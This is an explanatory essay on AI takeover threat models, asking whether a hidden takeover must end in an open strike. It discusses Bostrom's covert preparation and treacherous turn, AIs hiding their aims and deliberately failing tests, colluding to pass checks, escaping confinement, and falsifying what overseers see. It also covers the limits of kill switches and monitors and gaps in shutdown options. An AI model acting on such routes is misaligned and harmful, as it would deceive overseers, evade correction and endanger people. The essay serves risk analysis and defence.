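# Whether a Covert AI Takeover Must End in an Open Decisive Strike

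## What a covert takeover, a decisive strike and disempowerment mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize power and people lose control of their future. Researchers who worry about it mostly have in mind future systems that outperform people at planning, science and persuasion, and that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In many accounts, the AI at first hides its goals, because people could still switch it off, and gains influence by being useful. Some of these accounts end with the AI attacking openly to remove the remaining opposition, while in others people lose control without any attack.

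Suppose a country has come to trust one AI system after years of good results, and has handed it the power grid, research laboratories and the daily work of ministries. Nobody knows that the system is pursuing a different goal. Engineers can still cut the power to its data centres, and the cabinet can order them to. The AI might finish its takeover with an attack that, in a single night, disables the switch and incapacitates the people who could reach it. It might instead finish without an attack, by staying useful until the last engineer who knows how to cut the power has retired.

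### Basic terms

The AI in the example is carrying out a *covert takeover*, which means it is gaining lasting control over people without their knowledge. The AI itself can be in plain view as long as its bid for control stays hidden. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) allows that power-seeking systems might at some point operate in the open, with people supporting or tolerating them.

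A *decisive strike* is a single, bounded act or campaign by which an AI destroys or disables humans' ability to oppose it. A strike is *overt* if people recognise it, at the time, as a hostile act by an AI. This requires *attribution*, which means working out who or what caused a harmful event. If an AI causes a blackout and ministers blame a foreign government, the act is not overt, because they have recognised the hostility but not its source.

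*Disempowerment* is the lasting loss of people's ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not anyone dies. It can happen without a single machine ruler. Carlsmith compares the human position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no one person or institution runs it. Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. A covert takeover is an active loss of control, but either kind can end in disempowerment.

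*Shutdown capacity* is people's practical ability to stop an AI by switching it off, cutting its power or networks, or destroying its hardware. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Shutdown is the fallback when people can no longer direct or modify the model. The ability has to be practical because people may still have a switch when the consequences of using it have become unbearable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a future AI infrastructure to today's power grids, which nobody can turn off without immense damage. If stopping the AI in the example would also stop the hospitals and waterworks, the engineers have little shutdown capacity even though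 they have a switch.

The *treacherous turn*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the moment when an AI that cooperated because it was weak becomes strong enough to act against people and begins to do so. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that an AI might do this merely to act more autonomously or to hold off more powerful AIs, rather than to take over the world.

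The usual standard for whether an AI is strong enough to take over is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating the world may take much more power than destroying it, because a ruler may also have to be safe from later attacks. Sotala therefore defines a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, such as the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, even if the AI is eventually defeated.

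A hidden AI that waits to become stronger faces an *exposure risk*, the chance in a given period that people discover, shut down, retrain or replace it. A routine upgrade could replace it even if nobody suspected anything. If the risk were 2 percent a month, a figure invented for illustration, the AI would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting three years.

The *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer prevent or reverse a takeover, whether or not they have noticed it. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that this date matters more than the day AIs visibly take charge, and that it may come years earlier. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (to give it the goals its makers intend), and rival developers are about to build and release their own. The conquest could take years more, but the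 outcome would already be fixed. He defines the point slightly more broadly, as the loss of any significant ability to reduce the risk, and he grants that people might lose influence gradually over years, with no single date. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control would take extreme sacrifices from cases where it is impossible. Cases of the first kind fall before the point of no return.

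### Power over people and power to do things

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power over* someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales shows that the argument that people must lose power if AI gains it confuses the two.

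Bales calls illegitimate power over others domination, and it always has a loser. A coach who directs a willing team for the players' own good has power over them without dominating them. Power *to* do things can grow without anyone losing. When a researcher gets rich by curing cancer, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computers and technology help with almost any goal. This only supports expecting them to seek power *to* do things, so it isn't enough to conclude that people will be worse off, which requires power *over* people.

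So an AI can gain a great deal before people lose much. In the example, the grid fails less often each year, the laboratories turn out new drugs, and the ministries answer letters in a day. Both the AI and the citizens can do more than before, and the engineers still have their switch. On a stricter view of domination, which Bales reports without taking sides, people lose something if an AI can control them illegitimately, even if it doesn't use that ability. On that view, the citizens' loss starts early, though how early is arguable while the switch works.

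Bales describes several ways the country could still go from this happy state to disempowerment. An AI might take resources that people need, such as land or factories. It might use its wealth and technology to gain power over people, either to direct their labour or to stop them from interfering. It might also alter the physical world in ways that leave less room for people. These routes can lead to different kinds of loss. In what Bales calls incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation, though people may still live comfortably. Bales imagines them flourishing on Earth while AIs settle the rest of the galaxy and make all the larger decisions.

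How far an AI would pursue any of these routes depends on its goals. An AI built to advise on one stock trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling a civilisation, but one built to make as much money as possible, by any method and over any period, might benefit from controlling all of it. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals, and he finds the current arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

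In a later series of essays on the alignment problem, Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for situations in which people keep their power only because their efforts to restrict AIs succeed, because the AIs do not choose to take it, or because of some mix of the two. The term fits the country in the example. The dispute over strikes is about how people in that condition, in one country or worldwide, lose their power.

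### Four properties of a strike

The picture of a machine uprising combines four properties. A strike can be discrete (bounded in time), overt, violent, and decisive (ending people's ability to oppose the AI). Each property can occur without the other three, as some hypothetical cases show.

- One night the AI copies itself to a rented server abroad. The act is over by morning, nobody notices or gets hurt, and the engineers could still shut both copies down if they knew. This is discrete and nothing else.
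- A rogue AI defaces government websites year after year and signs its work. Everyone knows that a hostile machine is responsible, but there is no end to the campaign, no injury, and no real loss of human control. The campaign is only overt.
- An AI that sets drug doses for a hospital network lets a few inconvenient patients die each month, for years, and coroners put the deaths down to clerical error. This is violence that is neither bounded nor recognised, and it leaves the state's power where it was.
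- Over fifteen years the AI drafts a long series of maintenance rules, each of them sensible, and officials approve each one. By the end every breaker in the country obeys only the AI's software. Nobody was attacked and no date stands out, yet nobody can switch the AI off. The process is decisive and has none of the other properties.

A decisive *strike* is by definition both discrete and decisive, but it need not be overt or violent. If the AI had removed the manual controls in a single night, under the label of a routine software update, that would have been a decisive strike that nobody saw and that hurt nobody. An *open* decisive strike is a narrower category, because people must recognise it while it happens.

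Not all writers use the words this way. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones, using "decisive" to mean abrupt as well as final. On the accumulative path, many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. That last shock is discrete and final, but it need not be the act of an AI. Writers also disagree about whether there is a sharp threshold. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the foundational literature treated loss of control as binary, whereas later work treats it as something that varies in severity and over time.

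### Three readings of "must"

"A covert takeover must end in an open decisive strike" can mean three quite different things.

The claim that a covert takeover must end in an open decisive strike can be a claim about the meaning of "takeover". In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an online post by Carlsmith, one reader wrote that most people who discuss plots to take over the world mean violent or unlawful ones. Another replied with a case in which AIs lobby by legal means for the right to release waste heat, then boil the oceans with their factories. In an earlier version of the case, the AIs bribed politicians, and the first reader had been inclined to call that version violent anyway. If "takeover" includes an attack by definition, the claim is true, but people can still lose everything through a process with another name. Bales's definition requires only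 that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so, which the fifteen years of maintenance rules would arguably satisfy.

A subtler version of the claim about meaning starts from the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes as holding that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Even if he is right, that moment need not be a decisive strike, because the moment at which humanity failed could be a vote, a purchase or a missed inspection.

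The claim can also be about strategy, meaning that any sound plan for a takeover would include an open strike. The argument for this is that people who are free to act might shut the AI down or build a rival to it, so an AI with ambitious goals has a motive to remove their power to do so. But a single workable plan without a strike would refute the claim, and Bales gives reasons to think that such plans exist. Force invites retaliation, and people would retaliate with the help of whatever AIs they still controlled. Trade might secure human labour with fewer resources than force, as it often does between nations. And to stop people from being a threat, an AI might need only to deny them a few dangerous technologies.

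Bales adds that the motive to dominate people exists only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where an AI is strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need their work or fear their interference. An AI far above that zone would have little reason to control people, though it might still take the resources they need to live. The strategic claim therefore needs more support than the observation that people are an obstacle, although this doesn't prove that a peaceful plan would work against alert opponents.

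On the weakest reading, the claim is a forecast that most covert takeovers, if there are any, would end in an open strike. Neither the definitions of the terms nor a single counterexample can settle whether that forecast is right. The answer depends on how large a lead the AI has, how fast its risk of exposure grows, and how well it would do by continuing peacefully. Carlsmith allows that an AI's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, but also names destruction and coercion as one salient way of disempowering people.

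### What hangs on the answer

Governments and companies can prepare for an attack by installing alarms to detect it, keeping stockpiles and manual controls to survive it, and threatening retaliation to deter it. If every covert takeover had to include an open strike, any hidden AI attempting a takeover would have to get past these preparations, and defenders might stop it even if they never found out which systems were hostile. If a takeover can finish without a strike, the alarms may never go off, and manual controls would be worth having only if people kept using them.

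A deterrence scenario from Bales illustrates the difficulty. Humanity holds weapons so destructive and so well protected that attacking Earth is not worth the risk to AI systems that care only for themselves. The weapons prevent an attack, but the AIs take the rest of the galaxy, and humanity loses its say over nearly everything beyond Earth.

Even a certain strike would help a defender only if it came in time. An attack launched after the point of no return might be perfectly visible and give people nothing to do except watch. For this reason it is not enough to ask of a scenario, a model or a historical coup whether it ends in violence. Three questions get further:

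1. What power do people still hold just before the last step?
2. What act removes that power, and could anyone recognise the act for what it is?
3. What could a defender do at that moment?

In the country with the trusted AI, the people hold a switch that can shut it down. If the AI tries to seize the switch in one night, the defender can recognise the act and has perhaps minutes to cut the power by hand. If the last trained engineer retires instead, the people lose the ability to shut the AI down through an ordinary event. A defender could still order a shutdown drill that week, but would need some reason to think of it.

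## Bostrom's 2014 scenario of secret preparation followed by open action

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of an AI that hides until it can safely act openly. His takeover scenario assumes a single machine that far exceeds people in nearly every mental ability, has no peers, and wants to seize power. He argues separately that a machine could have reasons to want power even if its final goal were only to calculate the digits of pi, since people are both a resource and a possible threat to it.

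### The four phases

In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build what Bostrom calls a seed AI, a program that can improve its own intelligence. At first it depends on its programmers, who do most of the work of improving it, and a funding cut would be enough to end the project.

*Recursive self-improvement* begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as a fraction:

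rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Before the crossover, people supply most of the effort. Afterwards the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stayed constant and effort rose in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would grow exponentially. If recalcitrance rose steeply, growth could stall. Bostrom's scenario assumes an intelligence explosion. By the end of it, the AI has six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group, that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially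 exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

During *covert preparation*, the AI makes a long-term plan. It may hide how intelligent it has become and pretend to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it can talk them into connecting it to the internet or break out through a security flaw. Once online, it can take over more hardware and earn or steal money. It can act on the physical world through automated laboratories or through people it pays or deceives.

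Bostrom thinks a single pliable helper would probably be enough, and illustrates this with a plot by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about and researches AI risk. The AI works out which DNA sequences would produce proteins with particular functions, and emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order. A person the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled mixes the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds better machines.

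*Overt implementation* begins when the AI "has gained sufficient strength to obviate the need for secrecy". Until then, people who learned its aims could shut it down or change its goals. Once they can't, hiding only delays its work. In this scenario, the AI passes the point of no return before the open phase, while it still looks cooperative.

### Why good behaviour proves little

Bostrom's treacherous turn is an objection to a natural safety plan, in which developers keep the AI in a restricted test environment and release it only if it behaves in a friendly and responsible way. An AI with bad aims also has a reason to behave well there, because good behaviour gets it released. If it is intelligent enough to see this, it will pass the same tests as an AI with good aims.

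Some invented figures illustrate the argument. If one AI in ten has hidden aims, and such an AI passes every test that a well-meaning one passes, then after a thousand clean tests the chance that the AI has hidden aims is still one in ten. But if an AI with hidden aims revealed them in one test in a hundred, a hundred clean tests would lower the chance to about 4 percent, and a thousand would bring it close to zero. So the conclusion that good behaviour is no evidence of good aims holds for an AI that understands its situation and almost never slips, but testing still helps with one that slips more often.

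Bostrom expects the same problem with tests of ability. An AI might underreport its progress or deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm too early. Programmers could secretly inspect its code and internal workings, but an AI that suspected this might adjust its thinking.

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that tests on weaker systems don't settle the matter either. An AI can't weigh a real chance to defeat its makers until it is strong enough to have one. Researchers can simulate such a chance for a weaker system and train it not to act on it, but Yudkowsky expects this training to produce narrow fixes that would fail in a superintelligence.

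Experience could make people more confident in AI just as it becomes dangerous. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless vehicles sometimes crash and military drones sometimes kill civilians. Smarter versions cause fewer accidents, so the public, industry and many scientists conclude that smarter AI is safer. They are right about every system they have seen. Greater intelligence makes AI more dangerous only once an AI is intelligent enough to conceal its aims and strong enough to act on them.

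In Bostrom's formal definition of the treacherous turn, an AI that has grown strong enough strikes "without warning or provocation", becomes a singleton (a single power without opponents), and starts to remake the world to suit its goals. This definition includes a strike, but Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not try to survive if it expected its makers to give a successor similar goals. It could instead malfunction in a way that taught them a reassuring but false lesson, so that they would trust the successor more.

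In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. For a long time the best method it knows is to be helpful, charming and profitable. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If it is already strong enough, it acts at once, so even a perfect lie detector would have found no deceit beforehand.

The short definition currently in LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* does not include a strike. It describes an AI that turns on humanity once it can pursue its true objective without risk, but does not specify what turning on humanity involves.

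### What the open phase contains

Bostrom is more cautious about the open phase than in his definition of the treacherous turn, writing that it "might start with" a strike in which the AI eliminates humanity and any automatic systems that could intelligently oppose its plans. The AI would have developed its weapon and put it in place during the covert phase. If the weapon could copy itself, a microscopic stock would be enough to cover the world. Bostrom's example is a replicator that spreads everywhere at a concentration too low to detect, then multiplies at a set time into tiny factories that release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots that seek out people.

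In the next paragraph, Bostrom adds that if the AI is "sure of its invincibility to human interference", it may not target people directly. They may instead die from habitat destruction as it covers the Earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers.

Bostrom also mentions AIs that gain power by hijacking political processes, subtly manipulating financial markets, biasing the flow of information, or hacking weapons that people have built. The first three need no attack in the ordinary sense. He says all four may be unnecessarily slow for a machine that could build its own infrastructure at molecular speed, but he doesn't argue that they would fail.

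Bostrom is the standard source for the strike, but he does not treat it as necessary. He asks readers not to fixate on the details of any scenario, and his broader conclusion is that a superintelligence without peers or effective safety measures around it would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to serve its goals. Some retellings keep the strike uncertain, such as Grace's, which has the AI "perhaps killing the humans at the outset". Others include a strike against humanity as a regular step, as in the "classic takeover" in Sotala's list of scenarios.

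Whether the AI needs to strike depends on how strong it is when it begins to act openly. Bostrom starts the open phase once the AI is strong enough, but his variants fit two different levels of strength. At the lower level, the AI would win if it struck first, but people could still stop it if they discovered its aims in time. At the higher level, it could ignore anything people did. An AI at the lower level would have to remove human opposition before it could work openly. If it judged the risk of discovery small enough, it might instead stay hidden until it reached the higher level, where it would not need to strike. In a very fast intelligence explosion, the two levels might be only hours apart.

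The construction projects would be lethal and impossible to overlook, and people might well recognise that an AI was behind them. Even so, the projects would not amount to a decisive strike, because the armies and off switches people still had would have become useless during the covert phase, probably without anyone noticing. By the time the first reactor appeared, it would be too late to mount a defence.

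### Death in the same second

Yudkowsky's own version also uses mail-order proteins, but its attack ends more abruptly. The molecular machinery builds what he calls diamondoid bacteria, artificial microbes that reproduce using sunlight and common elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams, hide there, and attack on a timer. He writes that losing to a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

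Yudkowsky offers this plan as a lower bound, because if a person can think of a plan this effective, a far better planner should be able to find one at least as good. This reasoning is sound only if the plan would work. He bases the plan on analyses of what molecular machinery could physically do. He notes that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this objection less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts protein structures. But the plan also requires a beaker of mixed proteins to become a factory for much more capable machines, and that step is still speculative.

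Killing everyone at the same moment leaves people no time to respond. If an attack reached one city an hour before the next, engineers in the second city would have an hour to try to cut the power to the AI's data centres. Survivors might also bomb the hardware or start up a rival AI. Bostrom's replicator spreads in advance for the same reason, so that its effect is sudden and uniform. Elsewhere in his list, Yudkowsky describes the aim as striking people "before they know they're in a battle".

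Such an attack would be discrete, violent and decisive, but hardly overt. In Bostrom's "overt" phase the AI has stopped hiding, but if everyone dies in the same second, no one has time to recognise the attack. The most famous scenario of a final strike is therefore a poor example of an open one, and an alarm that detected it would give almost no warning.

Any chance of stopping the AI would come earlier, while it still depended on people and their laboratories. A firm might question an odd order for DNA, or the person with the vials might refuse to mix them. Later, investigators would have little to find, because Bostrom stipulates that the replicator is spread too thinly to detect.

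AI Impacts, a research group, objects that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Power stations and chip factories still need people to run and repair them. The objection does not apply to the AI that Yudkowsky assumes, which first gains capabilities that do not rely on human infrastructure, but it does apply to one that has a lethal weapon and no replacement for human labour. That AI would have to keep people alive while it built the replacement, and it would risk discovery throughout.

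### How large a lead the scenario needs

The main objection to both scenarios is that they require one system to be far ahead of everyone else. Soon after Bostrom's book came out, several critics doubted that this would happen. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review of the book, reported their arguments. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good parts, so there is no single place to improve it. He could see no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace questioned the crossover, the point after which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work. She found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it advances. If extra effort has little effect, an AI working to improve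 itself might not take off.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that progress might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Computers could then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but never reach superintelligence. He presented this as a hypothesis about which people could only make informed guesses. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, challenged the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom attributes humanity's physical power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, but Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect.

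If Hanson is right, other AIs would have abilities similar to the hidden AI's, and people could use some of them to watch or resist it. Yudkowsky accepts that others would catch up, and expects five more developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. But he doubts that people could play the AIs off against each other. In one example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a molecular machine, and another that secretly wants paperclips is assigned to check the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a motive to approve the machine.

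Yudkowsky concludes that several superintelligences could probably act as one, so people would again face, in effect, a single powerful attacker. His argument relies on the AIs being able to verify each other's commitments, which he says human-level minds cannot do. Rivalry among AIs that lack this ability might still give people some protection.

Sotala instead replies that an AI could be dangerous with a much smaller lead. He defines a major strategic advantage as the ability to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. An AI could have this advantage without being superhuman at everything, if it were good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation to overcome the defences it faced. Even human-level intelligence can do enormous damage in the right position, since anyone authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

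This reply supports the prediction of a catastrophe better than the prediction of a takeover, since the AI might still lose. An AI with so small a lead also has less reason to wait. If two AIs could each win with enough preparation, every month that one spends preparing gives the other a chance to move first. Either might attack with a slim chance of success if it expected its chances to get worse. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many flawed systems turn on people for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such strikes would be more likely than Bostrom's to happen openly, but less likely to be decisive. They could still make a worse attack easier, because the turmoil would weaken the institutions that had to control the next AI.

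But a decisive advantage need not lead to a strike or even an escape. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes so powerful that society cannot restrain it. The AI, which officially remains an adviser, writes code that people find hard to understand. That code quietly sabotages other AI projects until the company dominates the world.

Sotala (2016) points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that a single takeover can include both gradual and sudden gains in power. An AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to become far more powerful. It would already be inside the institutions that relied on it, with much of the access that Bostrom's AI has to break out to obtain.

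## Plans for shutting down a rogue AI, and how that ability could be lost

An AI with a smaller lead than Bostrom's could not ignore the people who are able to switch it off. The strongest argument that a covert takeover has to end in an open strike starts from those people. It has four premises:

1. While people can shut an AI down, it stays in control only if they choose not to.
2. An AI with ambitious long-term goals will want to end this dependence on their choice.
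3. To end it, the AI has to disable the people or the tools they would use.
4. People would notice this and recognise it as an attack by an AI.

The premise about control is hard to dispute because it follows from what it means to be able to shut something down. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* why an AI would want to end the dependence. They suppose that training has given an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of mental tasks, goals that conflict with what people want. They expect such an AGI to gain power at people's expense for two reasons. With some kinds of power, such as military power, one side's gain is the other's loss. People would also probably use their power to disable or correct the AGI, which gives it an incentive to disempower them.

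An AI with a brief task, such as advising on one stock trade, would have little incentive of this kind. Ngo and colleagues cite two kinds of theoretical work to show that many other goals could create it. One is a model in which agents disable their own off switches. The other is a set of proofs that the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead to positions that would also be useful for many other goals. These results concern idealised agents, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own concepts are still abstract and informal.

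The premises about disabling people and being noticed are weaker, and Ngo and colleagues themselves sketch a takeover that does not fit them. AGIs working as personal assistants manipulate users emotionally, give them biased information and take over more and more of their decisions, until the AGIs effectively control large corporations or other influential organisations without attacking anyone. In another sketch, which does fit the argument for a strike, AGIs invent new weapons, get into the factories that can make them, and use the weapons to extort or attack people. Even if an AI does have to disable people's tools, it might do so gradually rather than in a strike.

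### What people need in order to stop an AI

An AI can be shut down only if someone notices that something is wrong, works out which system is responsible, has the authority to act, and can reach every machine on which the AI runs. Everyone else must also be able to tolerate the consequences of the shutdown.

The strongest AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Developers therefore combine several defences. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants shutdown to eventually be fully automatic for severe problems.

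Noticing the problem is already difficult. Anthropic, another leading developer, tested its own AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitors caught 8 attacks every time and never caught 20. Because the testers designed these attacks specially, the result isn't a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour. The nonprofit METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

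Other tools stop an AI by taking away what it needs. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent uses to do its work. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that AI chips should run only with a valid licence. People could then stop an AI without knowing exactly where it was, which would be a great advantage over other switches. But the chips would need much better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to them would have to agree to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones.

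The authority to order a shutdown is also unsettled. In the United States, the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu, who introduced the bill with Moran, complains that there is currently no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

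### RAND's three last resorts

Most of these measures work only on machines that people can find and control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world. He assumes the AI can survive without human maintenance and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines only options the country might carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect, so he leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

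The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A warhead that explodes less than 100 kilometres up can produce a field of about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and might destroy the components connected to it. But the field exceeds three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also have to recover between explosions, which would take an unknown length of time.

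Even then, the AI might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. A pulse could wreck the power grid, which would deprive the AI of electricity but also cripple the people fighting whatever was left of it. Unless the United States had convinced other nuclear powers of its intentions, the explosions would look to them like the start of a nuclear war.

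Shutting down the internet would be less violent, and would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers several ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks use the border gateway protocol to tell each other where to send traffic. If all the companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, though, and nobody publishes a full list of them.
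- **Names.** The domain name system translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters on American territory. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. People need the names, whereas an AI could simply use the numbers.
- **Cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites and private networks.

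All of these would interrupt finance, public safety and the control of critical infrastructure. They would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

The remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices. But the hunter would need great freedom to defeat the rogue AI, and the more freedom it had, the harder it would be for people to control. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other options, but they are still highly speculative.

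Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends that governments plan joint responses before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. If he is right, such an AI may not need to disable these tools, because they would not work well enough to stop it. It might still treat them as a threat, since a nuclear pulse could badly damage it even if it survived. But most of people's ability to shut down an AI lies in the local measures that Vermeer sets aside, and an AI can escape many of those by moving.

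### Sabotage by a rival state

Foreign governments might also stop an AI that its own country could not or would not stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival would begin with espionage. It might then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performed poorly and its developers could not be sure why. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. It could then attack data centres with missiles, though the paper describes this as unlikely to be necessary. In the worst case, the rival could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

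The host country could do little to prevent this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Winning over or disabling one government would therefore not be enough for a hidden AI, because foreign governments have their own means of destroying its hardware.

But the plan is designed for rivalry between states, and several parts of it would work badly against a hidden AI. Threats to a country's other assets might deter its government, but not an AI that did not care what happened to the country. The sabotage is also a response to visibly dangerous projects, whereas a hidden AI would look like a successful product. The plan also encourages rivals to spare data centres that only run consumer services, which is where a widely trusted AI might be running. If the AI had already copied itself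 elsewhere, destroying one data centre would not stop it, and the attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Karnofsky's argument: numbers and a safe base

Holden Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays on the long-term effects of AI, argues that AIs could defeat all of humanity even if none of them were superintelligent. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He considers only whether AIs could do this, not why they would want to.

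His argument is about numbers. Developers need far more computing power to create an AI than to run it. Karnofsky supposes that it takes 10^30 calculations to train the first AI that can do roughly any job a person can do from a computer, and that one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second to run. The calculations used for training would then be enough to run a copy for:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

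So the developer could use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 5 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. The inputs come from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, assuming such an AI arrives around 2036, and they could be badly wrong. But even if the estimate of 300 million is ten times too high, there would still be 30 million skilled workers.

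One reader objected that a developer who had spent nearly everything on training could not afford to run all these copies. Karnofsky replied that once the AI had proved transformative, the developer could probably raise at least as much money as it had spent. Another reader asked why AIs built for different purposes would cooperate. Karnofsky was unsure, but thought it reasonably likely that AIs would share many goals if developers built them all in very similar ways. His argument depends on this cooperation, because AIs that worked for people would cancel out some of the advantage in numbers.

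Even a large number of AIs is vulnerable while most of them run in a few places, because people could attack or shut down those places. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to need "AI headquarters", his term for property where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. They might recruit people to rent the property through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment. Or they might use a company's own servers as the headquarters and falsify what the company sees, so that the servers appear to be doing profitable work.

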